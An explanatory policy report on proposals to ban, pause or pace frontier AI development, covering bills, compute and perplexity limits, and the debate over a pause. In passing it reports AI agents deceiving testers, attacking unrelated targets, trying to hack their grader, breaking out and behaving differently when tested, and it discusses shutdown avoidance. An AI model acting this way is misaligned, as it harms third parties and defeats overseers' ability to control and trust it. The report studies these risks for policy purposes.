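The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, at the doubling rates cited by the United Nations panel, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete would grow 6- to 23-fold.

All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk. The Democrats' victory in November helps explain the change, so Coxon and Amodei don't deserve all the credit. But Trump is still president. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect put his administration's existing approach to releases into law, which might make it easier for him to accept. However, he would have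 to give up some of his freedom to decide case by case.

### Whether concern lasted

Polls do not show whether the warnings made the public more worried. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask similar people the same question before and after September. The AI Policy Institute's June survey would be a poor baseline because 84% of likely voters already agreed that the risk of losing control was serious, leaving little room to detect a rise. Transformer's poll, published in early December, found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, but this question was about policy rather than worry. Without an earlier result for comparison, it also can't show whether opinion had changed.

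The evidence on legislators is somewhat better. In September many said only that Congress had to do something, but within three months some had written detailed bills. Moran, who had called for prudence in September, argued in a December article for Transformer that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. This shows that at least some members of both parties thought the issue would still matter in the 2028 election. However, most members have not sponsored or cosponsored any of the three bills, and a legislator can respond to voters' worries without sharing them.

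Congress was also spending time on other AI issues. In the week that Beyer and Schiff presented their proposals, House and Senate committees questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about whether its chips had been diverted to China. Members of both parties attacked him and were already planning more hearings and probably subpoenas.

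## Proposals to ban, pause or slow advanced AI

The three bills before Congress in December 2026 would regulate how companies develop and release frontier models, but would let them keep developing more capable ones. Other proposals from 2026 concern whether and how soon anyone should build the most powerful systems, a question senators seldom raised in 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced development. The Labour MP Alex Sobel wants a British ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants companies and governments to slow development without stopping it, which he calls "pacing the frontier".

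*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, reach a specified level of capability. The term comes from an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. The letter asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, whereas the 2023 pause letter had demanded an immediate halt.

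### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. They announced it on 3 September in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and unveiled it on 23 September.

The ban covers "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines this as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report (Cappelletti, 2026), describes the first test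 only as exceeding human ability. The difference is large because a system that merely matches humans would usually count as AGI, not superintelligence.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Including precursors gives the ban a chance to work in time, because a law that applied only once a system could overthrow a government would apply too late.

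The pause would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, with advice from a scientific board. After that, companies would have to submit a plan to the department before developing such a system and get its final approval before releasing it to the public. Some violations could be punished with 20 years in prison.

The pause would therefore have no fixed end date and would last until the department met a condition. Congress would have to fund the department, and the president would have to appoint people to run it. A president who disliked the law could end the pause quickly by having the department issue weak rules, while delays in filling the posts would prolong it.

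Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that he preferred "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress and will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027.

### Sobel's private member's bill

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is meant to prevent the kind of emergency in which his separate "kill switch" amendment would have let a minister order a shutdown. ControlAI drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes three parts: a ban on developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom, monitoring and restriction of its precursors, and a first step towards Britain leading talks on an international agreement.

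A domestic ban would have a limited direct effect because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google could move the relevant work abroad. ControlAI presents the ban as a way to start negotiations, which is a more realistic purpose.

The bill is very unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP who is not a minister, and *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' Out-Law News, notes that such bills very rarely become law because parliamentary time is short. The government controls most of that time, and ministers had declined to support a moratorium in January. The more promising route is for a government to adopt the idea and introduce its own bill, as happened with the Big Ask campaign's climate law.

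### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes steps that each need agreement from more people than the last, though he doesn't insist that they be taken strictly in order.

The first step is for every frontier company to give evaluators from outside organisations such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. This step makes the others possible, because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

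In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible, and would have to work out how to verify compliance.

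Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and turns parts of the plan into principles for legislation: required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally. Amodei would keep American export controls while the United States sought an understanding with China.

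### How the proposals differ

| | Sanders and Casar | Sobel | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the limit | Superintelligence or a precursor trait; for the pause, being among the most advanced systems | Superintelligence or its precursors | Capabilities that grow faster than safety work |
| Who decides | A new federal department | Parliament, by passing the ban | Companies together, with governments' support |
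| How compliance is checked | Development plans and approval before release | Monitoring of precursors | Evaluators inside each company |
| What ends it | New safety rules end the pause; the ban is permanent | The ban is a first step towards an international agreement | Evaluators confirm that a model is safe enough |
| What happens abroad | The United States seeks agreements to ban superintelligence | Britain seeks to lead negotiations | Democracies coordinate, then approach authoritarian states |

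The two bills would ban building certain things, whereas Amodei would let companies build almost anything if they went slowly enough and checked their work. His plan therefore depends heavily on who judges what is slow enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by calling for legislation, although at least one critic thought the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated a month earlier was weak.

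A limit in one country also leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress.

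### One model under each proposal

Suppose an American company plans to train a model with 8 × 10^25 calculations. The company expects the model to write most of the code for its successor and, without safeguards, to help a chemist design a weapon.

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the company could not begin during the pause if its model counted as one of the most advanced. Once the rules were in place, the company would have to submit its plan. A truthful plan would reveal the weapons trait, giving the department grounds to refuse. If the trait appeared only in later testing, the company would already have a system that the law forbids.

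Sobel's bill would apply only to models developed in Britain. A company could train a model in Texas without breaching the ban, and British law would have to cover the use of that model in London separately.

Under Amodei's plan, the company could start training. The embedded evaluators would see the results as they arrived, including any sign that the model helped with weapons, and would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. If rival companies had agreed on a common limit, they would expect the company to delay the model until the evaluators were satisfied. If the company went ahead anyway, the evaluators could only report it, unless Congress had made the arrangement binding.

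### Whether today's models have the precursor traits

Critics of the Sanders and Casar bill argue that existing models already have the precursor traits, so a ban meant for future systems would cover products in daily use. They are right on a literal reading, at least if one trait is enough to trigger the ban. Deception is the clearest case, since an AI agent invented people to vouch for its malicious code during the British institute's hacking tests. Existing models can probably also help with weapons, because several developers could not rule this out for their models in 2025 and models have improved greatly since.

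Whether a system has the third trait depends on what "modify its own functions" means. An agent can already rewrite its stored instructions or the software around it. A stricter definition would require it to change its own weights, though AI now does part of the research that produces the next model.

Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably wants a narrower reading. For weapons, the bill could define "uplift" as help beyond what a textbook or search engine offers, much as SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Deception is harder to define, since nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. Clear drafting is especially important because the bill includes prison terms, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

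The definition of superintelligence has the same weakness if it includes systems that "match" human performance. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. If it is with an average person, the permanent ban would apply now, because a leading model of 2026 would match an average person in law, mathematics, programming and many other subjects.

### Why a compute threshold can miss capable models

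Legislators have often avoided such definitions by regulating training compute. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. SB 1047 and SB 53 both set their compute thresholds at 10^26 calculations. If each chip performs 10^15 useful calculations per second, 10,000 chips would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

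In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. A colleague of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, clarified that the count included post-training. A law that applied only above 10^26 operations would miss all of these models, as well as a hypothetical model trained with 8 × 10^25.

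In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) described the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement concerned "most" models and was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26. That is correct, so the threshold might still catch the most capable models, but it would give little protection if smaller ones are also dangerous.

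Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same result, a model that took 10^26 calculations in one year would take 3.3 × 10^25 the next and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, as SB 1047 would have allowed, but would then have to supervise more and more companies. backslashN worried about a further problem with an international agreement. One plan assumed that developers could safely publish new methods because inspectors would monitor every data centre large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if a dangerous model fits in a small data centre.

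### Limits on measured capability

An alternative is to measure the model. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed doing this with a number that developers already track. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually follow received probabilities p₁ to p_N, the model's loss is

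L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, falls as the model gets better at predicting text. At a loss of 0.7 the perplexity is about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would cross a limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

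OpenAI's figures suggest there may be little time to prepare. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models would take 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window from 0.7 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the later one.

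Limiting loss has some advantages. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe. They still think a perplexity limit would be less useful than other ways of pacing AI development.

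The main drawback of a limit on loss is that it covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its model much more capable at that stage while staying above the limit.

Companies also can't compare their figures directly. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this if everyone used the same text. That text would have to stay secret from the people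 training the models, or they could train on it.

A determined developer could also manipulate the measured loss. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would look poor. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low loss can go, or which dangerous abilities correspond to a given loss.

Kaplan's article also plots models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Such an index reflects what a model learned after pre-training. However, evaluators can calculate it only once they have a working model, and some models perform differently when they recognise a test. A sensible limit would probably use loss as an early warning and tests of the finished model as a second check.

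### Limiting the compute that goes into research

Companies could also limit the compute they use to make models more capable, without having to measure the models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. The company would log each job on its chips, including the model, the data and the number of chip-hours, then classify the jobs and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that simple logs would be too easy to falsify, but they think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

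If total compute stayed the same, the cut would reduce capabilities research by 70%. But a company that expanded its total compute 3.3-fold could do as much capabilities research as before, so limiting the share of compute used for capabilities research works only with some restriction on growth in total compute.

A policy to slow capabilities research also has to define what counts as such research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that includes some harmless work to one that misses harmful work, because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their projects. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything a company does, because it would also restrict safety research and public access to models.

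### What 24 experts expected to work

In January and February 2025, before any of these proposals appeared, the research organisation RAND asked 24 experts based in the United States which legal measures might reduce the probability of a catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the study. The experts considered 11 kinds of measures over three rounds, using the Delphi method, which lets participants revise their views after seeing the group's.

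The participants were not optimistic about most of the proposals, and grew more sceptical about their feasibility as the study went on. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

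The Sanders and Casar bill relies mostly on measures the experts ranked low, while Amodei's first step is close to those they ranked high. But the experts judged feasibility as well as desirability, so a measure could rank low because they expected Congress to reject it, even if it would work well once in force. Their answers also predate 2026. By December of that year, an administration hostile to AI legislation was telling developers to hire outside auditors, which few people would have predicted in early 2025.

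Romanosky and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from lawsuits or prosecution when they look for dangerous flaws in good faith. These would support any of the proposals, because someone must be free to report that a company has crossed a limit, whoever sets it.

### Which voluntary commitments companies had kept

Anthropic had begun Amodei's first step, the only one a company can take alone. Amodei reports in his November essay that embedded evaluators had started work. The company had said in September that the evaluators would come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The public may still see only redacted versions of their findings, as it did with METR's.

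Companies had also published more about their own progress. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI released its perplexity figures in November, though Pachocki acknowledged that they showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve in December.

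The leading companies had not agreed on a joint limit. Kaplan was still writing on 4 December that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, which suggests they had no such limit yet. OpenAI's pause in training earlier in the autumn was its own decision.

Six companies had also signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration later told developers to arrange outside audits, but these were not due until the end of December.

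Amodei's third step had made the least progress. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help the two governments after something goes wrong, but it doesn't limit what either country's companies can build.

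## The case for and against a pause

Some people fear that the first serious AI accident could be too severe to recover from, so they want governments to act beforehand by pausing the development of AI above some level of capability. Opponents think a pause would fail, or would do more harm than good if it succeeded. Some of these opponents, including Dario Amodei, also take the danger very seriously.

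### An absolute halt and a conditional one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the most complete halt, because they expect superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill everyone, whatever its builders intend. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a treaty that would stop research towards superintelligence worldwide and put AI chips under international inspection. They would set the threshold for inspection low, at about eight of the best chips of 2024. If a country refused to comply, they would accept an attack on its data centres as a last resort. Slowing development would not satisfy them, because they expect a slower race to end in superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

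Others want a pause only if certain conditions arise. In their July 2026 letter, the employees wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). A signatory could therefore believe it was not yet time to slow down. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane likewise wrote that his company would support international methods for deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", according to Huamani.

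The campaign group PauseAI wants a pause, but mainly an international one under a treaty that China also signs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the group to show that even people who want to stop AI progress seldom ask the United States to stop alone.

### Whether people would get a second chance

The main argument for a pause is that the harm could be irreversible. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning in steps. Developers struggle to specify what they want, much as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, an AI system with a slightly wrong goal would still tend to keep itself switched on and acquire resources. If it could also improve itself, it might quickly become far more capable than people, and could then successfully resist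 correction. People could not learn from such a failure afterwards, as engineers did when they made aircraft safe by studying crashes.

One common reply is that people will have many opportunities to intervene, because to cause a catastrophe a system would have to fail in training, in testing and in use without anyone stopping it. The Hugging Face incident gives this reply some support, because researchers discovered and investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, and the damage was small.

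But the same incident shows how long a problem can go unnoticed. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and found out only after the attack. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that catching a system too weak to escape tells us little about whether we could catch one strong enough to do so. Evidence from weak systems can't fully answer this argument, so it is hard to refute or confirm.

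### Safety work, institutions and time

Supporters of a slowdown also argue that methods for controlling AI are falling behind its capabilities, and that governments are even further behind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years, models went from hardly being able to produce one sensible line of code to writing most of the code the big AI companies use.

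If AI keeps speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, AI will advance more in each month a government spends deliberating than in the month before. People also lose their ability to judge the research as machines do more of it, so a government that waits for clearer evidence may have fewer people who can interpret it when it comes.

A good reply is that AI can speed up safety research too. Whether safety research then catches up with capabilities research depends on how easily people can check the results. Researchers can check whether a model has become better at programming by running its programs, but checking whether it has become honest takes longer because they must rule out that it has only learned to appear honest. Faster research therefore probably helps capabilities more than safety, though nobody has measured by how much.

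The developers' own warnings strengthen the case for a pause. Amodei describes OpenAI's agents as a fanatical collective that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed members for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. These warnings may also serve the companies' commercial interests, but few outsiders have seen as much of the evidence as the developers have.

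Still, the people giving these warnings are not a representative sample. Of the 1,134 people who signed the July letter, 533 worked for Anthropic, a company that has always attracted people worried about AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, another leading developer, opposes a coordinated slowdown. Many of the scenarios also depend on politics or war, and knowing how to build models does not make someone an expert in either. Nor does a warning about the danger establish what should be done about it, and Amodei himself rejects a full pause.

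### What patients would lose

The most serious moral objection to a pause is that delay could harm people AI would have helped. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the benefits, every year of delay would lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. The poor might lose most, because they have the least access to the doctors and teachers whose work AI could do cheaply.

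People who favour a slowdown answer that a pause on new frontier models would leave existing ones in use. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) also assumes that companies would keep deploying AI while they slowed their research. A hospital could keep using the models it has, and companies could build better tools around them. New drugs also need trials in patients, so delaying new models by a year would not delay every cure by a year.

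This answer is convincing for benefits that today's models can already deliver, but it doesn't address patients whose diseases only a stronger model could cure. Whether a pause is worth the deaths it would cause depends on how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause letter was that researchers cannot easily study a danger in models too weak to show it. The models of that year could not deceive people or plan attacks well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Nobody could say what they would have done with the six extra months the letter asked for.

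Amodei thinks the objection no longer applies because current models deceive, cheat and break into computers, which gives researchers plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful about what researchers could do with a year or two. They think a method that works on a model people can control may fail on one they can't, and that the first such failure would kill everyone. This is a reason for a much longer pause, but it also makes it unclear how a pause could end safely. They put some hope in making human researchers more intelligent, which would take decades if it worked at all.

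### A jump after the pause

Chip production and research can continue during a pause on training. Suppose the supply of chips triples during a one-year pause, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. When training resumes, a developer could train a model with the equivalent of nine times as much compute as before. Researchers call the resources that build up unused during a pause an overhang. Without the pause, developers would have made the ninefold increase in several steps, and people could have learned from each one.

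The obvious remedy is to lift the pause in stages, for instance by letting developers double their effective compute only after passing certain tests. But this requires an authority that companies will still obey when each could gain a large lead by going first. Governments could also limit chip production during the pause, at a much higher economic cost. The problem is smaller for pacing than for a halt because developers never stop completely and can use spare chips to serve customers or do safety research.

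### Who would gain power

Critics also fear that a pause would entrench today's leading companies, since licences and inspections favour large firms. A limit on public releases could leave companies free to use stronger models privately. *America First* notes that slowing the release of new capabilities might slow progress inside companies much less, in which case only their own staff would have the best AI.

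A pause could also give governments too much power. To enforce a worldwide limit of eight chips, inspectors would have to search many buildings, and a state that acquired such powers to prevent extinction might keep them for other purposes.

Karpf points out that a few companies already dominate AI, which partly answers the concern that a pause would concentrate power. A pause could even reduce concentration by letting smaller companies catch up with the leaders. The effect depends on the rules. A cap on everyone's most capable models, including those used only internally, would hold back the leaders most, whereas a costly approval process would hold back newcomers.

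### Doubts about the danger itself

A pause would be pointless if the danger were imaginary or remote. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, and people to learn to control it as they go. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by improving cyberdefences, than restrict AI to a few developers, which they think would make society more fragile.

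Slow adoption is a reason to worry less about some dangers but not others. A hospital may take years to trust an AI system with prescriptions, but a criminal group can use a new model the day it appears, and OpenAI's agents broke out before the company had released the model to anyone. Slow adoption also weakens an argument against a pause. If organisations take decades to benefit from new AI, delaying frontier AI by a year would harm patients much less than Amodei's hopes imply.

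Philosophers have attacked the reasoning behind loss of control more directly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the claim that AI systems with many different goals will seek power. He separates three statements that its supporters often run together:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
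- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that the first statement may be true but thinks leading arguments fail to establish the third. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system could likewise find power useful without being willing to sacrifice humanity for it. Slight misalignment is not enough either, since a system that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned but harmless.

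Thorstad then considers why training might produce much worse goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He infers that language models understand instructions too well to make such crude errors.

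Other researchers have tried to prove the claim mathematically. In the best-known theorem, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to reach valuable future states. They aim to show that, in a certain sense, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. Switching an agent off leaves it with no options, so under most reward functions it would do better by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that this still does not show that real agents would disempower humanity.

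Thorstad's distinctions are useful, but his GPT-4o example is weak. A model that answers a moral question correctly may still act differently during a long task, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked a company without being asked to. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Thorstad could fairly answer that none of these agents tried to disempower humanity. The incidents show that models can pursue goals at others' expense, but they do not show how far stronger models would go.

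Thorstad argues only that supporters have not proved their claim, not that the risk is negligible. A legislator deciding on a pause does not need proof that catastrophe is likely, only a reason to think its probability is high enough to justify a pause despite its drawbacks.

### How far ahead the United States is

In Washington, the most forceful objection to a pause has been that China would take the lead. Amodei himself thinks a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world. He expects that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take the safety risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that even Amodei's slowdown would go too far.

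The belief that the first country to develop AGI would gain irreversible dominance is older than the current models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it as one reason the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

The size of the American lead depends heavily on what is being measured. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses benchmark scores to compare the best public closed models with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, which was made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI made a similar comparison for cybersecurity in October.

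| Measure | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute | About 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Total AI compute | About 10 to 1 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Compute of one leading company against a Chinese counterpart | About 3.5 to 1 | Parrack |
| General benchmark scores | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The gap between American and Chinese models may be longer than three months because American companies have stronger models they have not released, although Chinese companies may have some too. If progress has accelerated, a one-month gap also means a larger difference in capability than it used to. But the gap could vanish if China stole the weights of a leading American model. Parrack warns that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state, and argues that pacing would give them time to do so.

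Benchmark scores do not measure national power either. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would be leading in. The United States could have the best mathematical model while China had more AI in its factories and robots. A lead in drones requires minerals, factories and engineers as well as AI. He accepts that the United States should not simply stop while China continues, but wants anyone who invokes the race to say which advantage would let one country defeat the other.

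Parrack considers the large lead in compute more important than the short lead in models. Having 3.5 times as much compute may make an American company's research only about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival's, because researchers cannot divide every problem into parallel experiments. Those figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.87). If the two companies had equally good models, the American one could match its rival's research with about 29% of its own compute (1/3.5) and use the rest for safety and customers.

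Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same advantage. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says the democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their lead. Both arguments depend on keeping advanced chips out of China.

One weakness of Parrack's argument is that China could pool its companies' chips, while American competitors might not. If the Chinese company in his comparison held a third of its country's AI compute, pooling would reduce the American company's advantage from a factor of 3.5 to about 1.2. American companies could cooperate in response, but competition law might prevent this unless the government helped.

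Astral Codex Ten estimates that the modest safety rules campaigners have concretely proposed would reduce the American advantage in the AI race by only 1% or 2%. A long pause by the United States alone would reduce it far more, so evidence that ordinary regulation is compatible with keeping that advantage does not show that a pause is.

### Why Amodei would slow only by as much as the lead

Amodei claims that, without China's agreement, democracies can delay AI development only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they delayed longer. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. If the American companies stop, China catches up after six months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up after 12 months, but they make only six months of progress in that time, so the delay is six months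 in both cases.

He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but public estimates put the lead at three to seven months. A slowdown no longer than the lead would give researchers less time than he says they could use. To get the full year or two, the United States would need a larger lead or an agreement with China. This helps explain why he combines pacing with stricter limits on chip sales.

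The limit is looser if a slower America also slows China, as Lifland and colleagues argue. *America First* reaches a similar conclusion about open models, based on researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what explains their performance. If half of China's speed depends on American progress, then when America drops to half speed, China drops to three quarters and closes the gap by only a quarter of a month each month. A six-month lead would then last 24 months, allowing a 12-month delay. Nobody knows whether the true share is close to half, and it would probably fall if China had to do more of its own research.

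Parrack argues that pacing might not slow the United States at all. Safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A company that paced itself could avoid some of those setbacks and might finish sooner. The argument is plausible for modest pacing but not for a long halt.

Bauschard raises two deeper objections to Amodei's rule. The first is that a large American lead could be dangerous if it made Chinese leaders think they had one last chance to act, for instance against Taiwan. The second is that Amodei assumes AI will obey the government that leads in it, yet warns elsewhere in the same essay that AI may escape human control. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that neither country can win a race to build something that would kill everyone in both.

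### What Beijing and Washington said in September

Beijing reacted to Amodei's essay with hostility. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. To Beijing, his plan for a slowdown looked much like a plan to keep China behind. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

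Beijing did not dismiss the danger itself. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Trump, by contrast, answered the calls for a slowdown by saying America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and the channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

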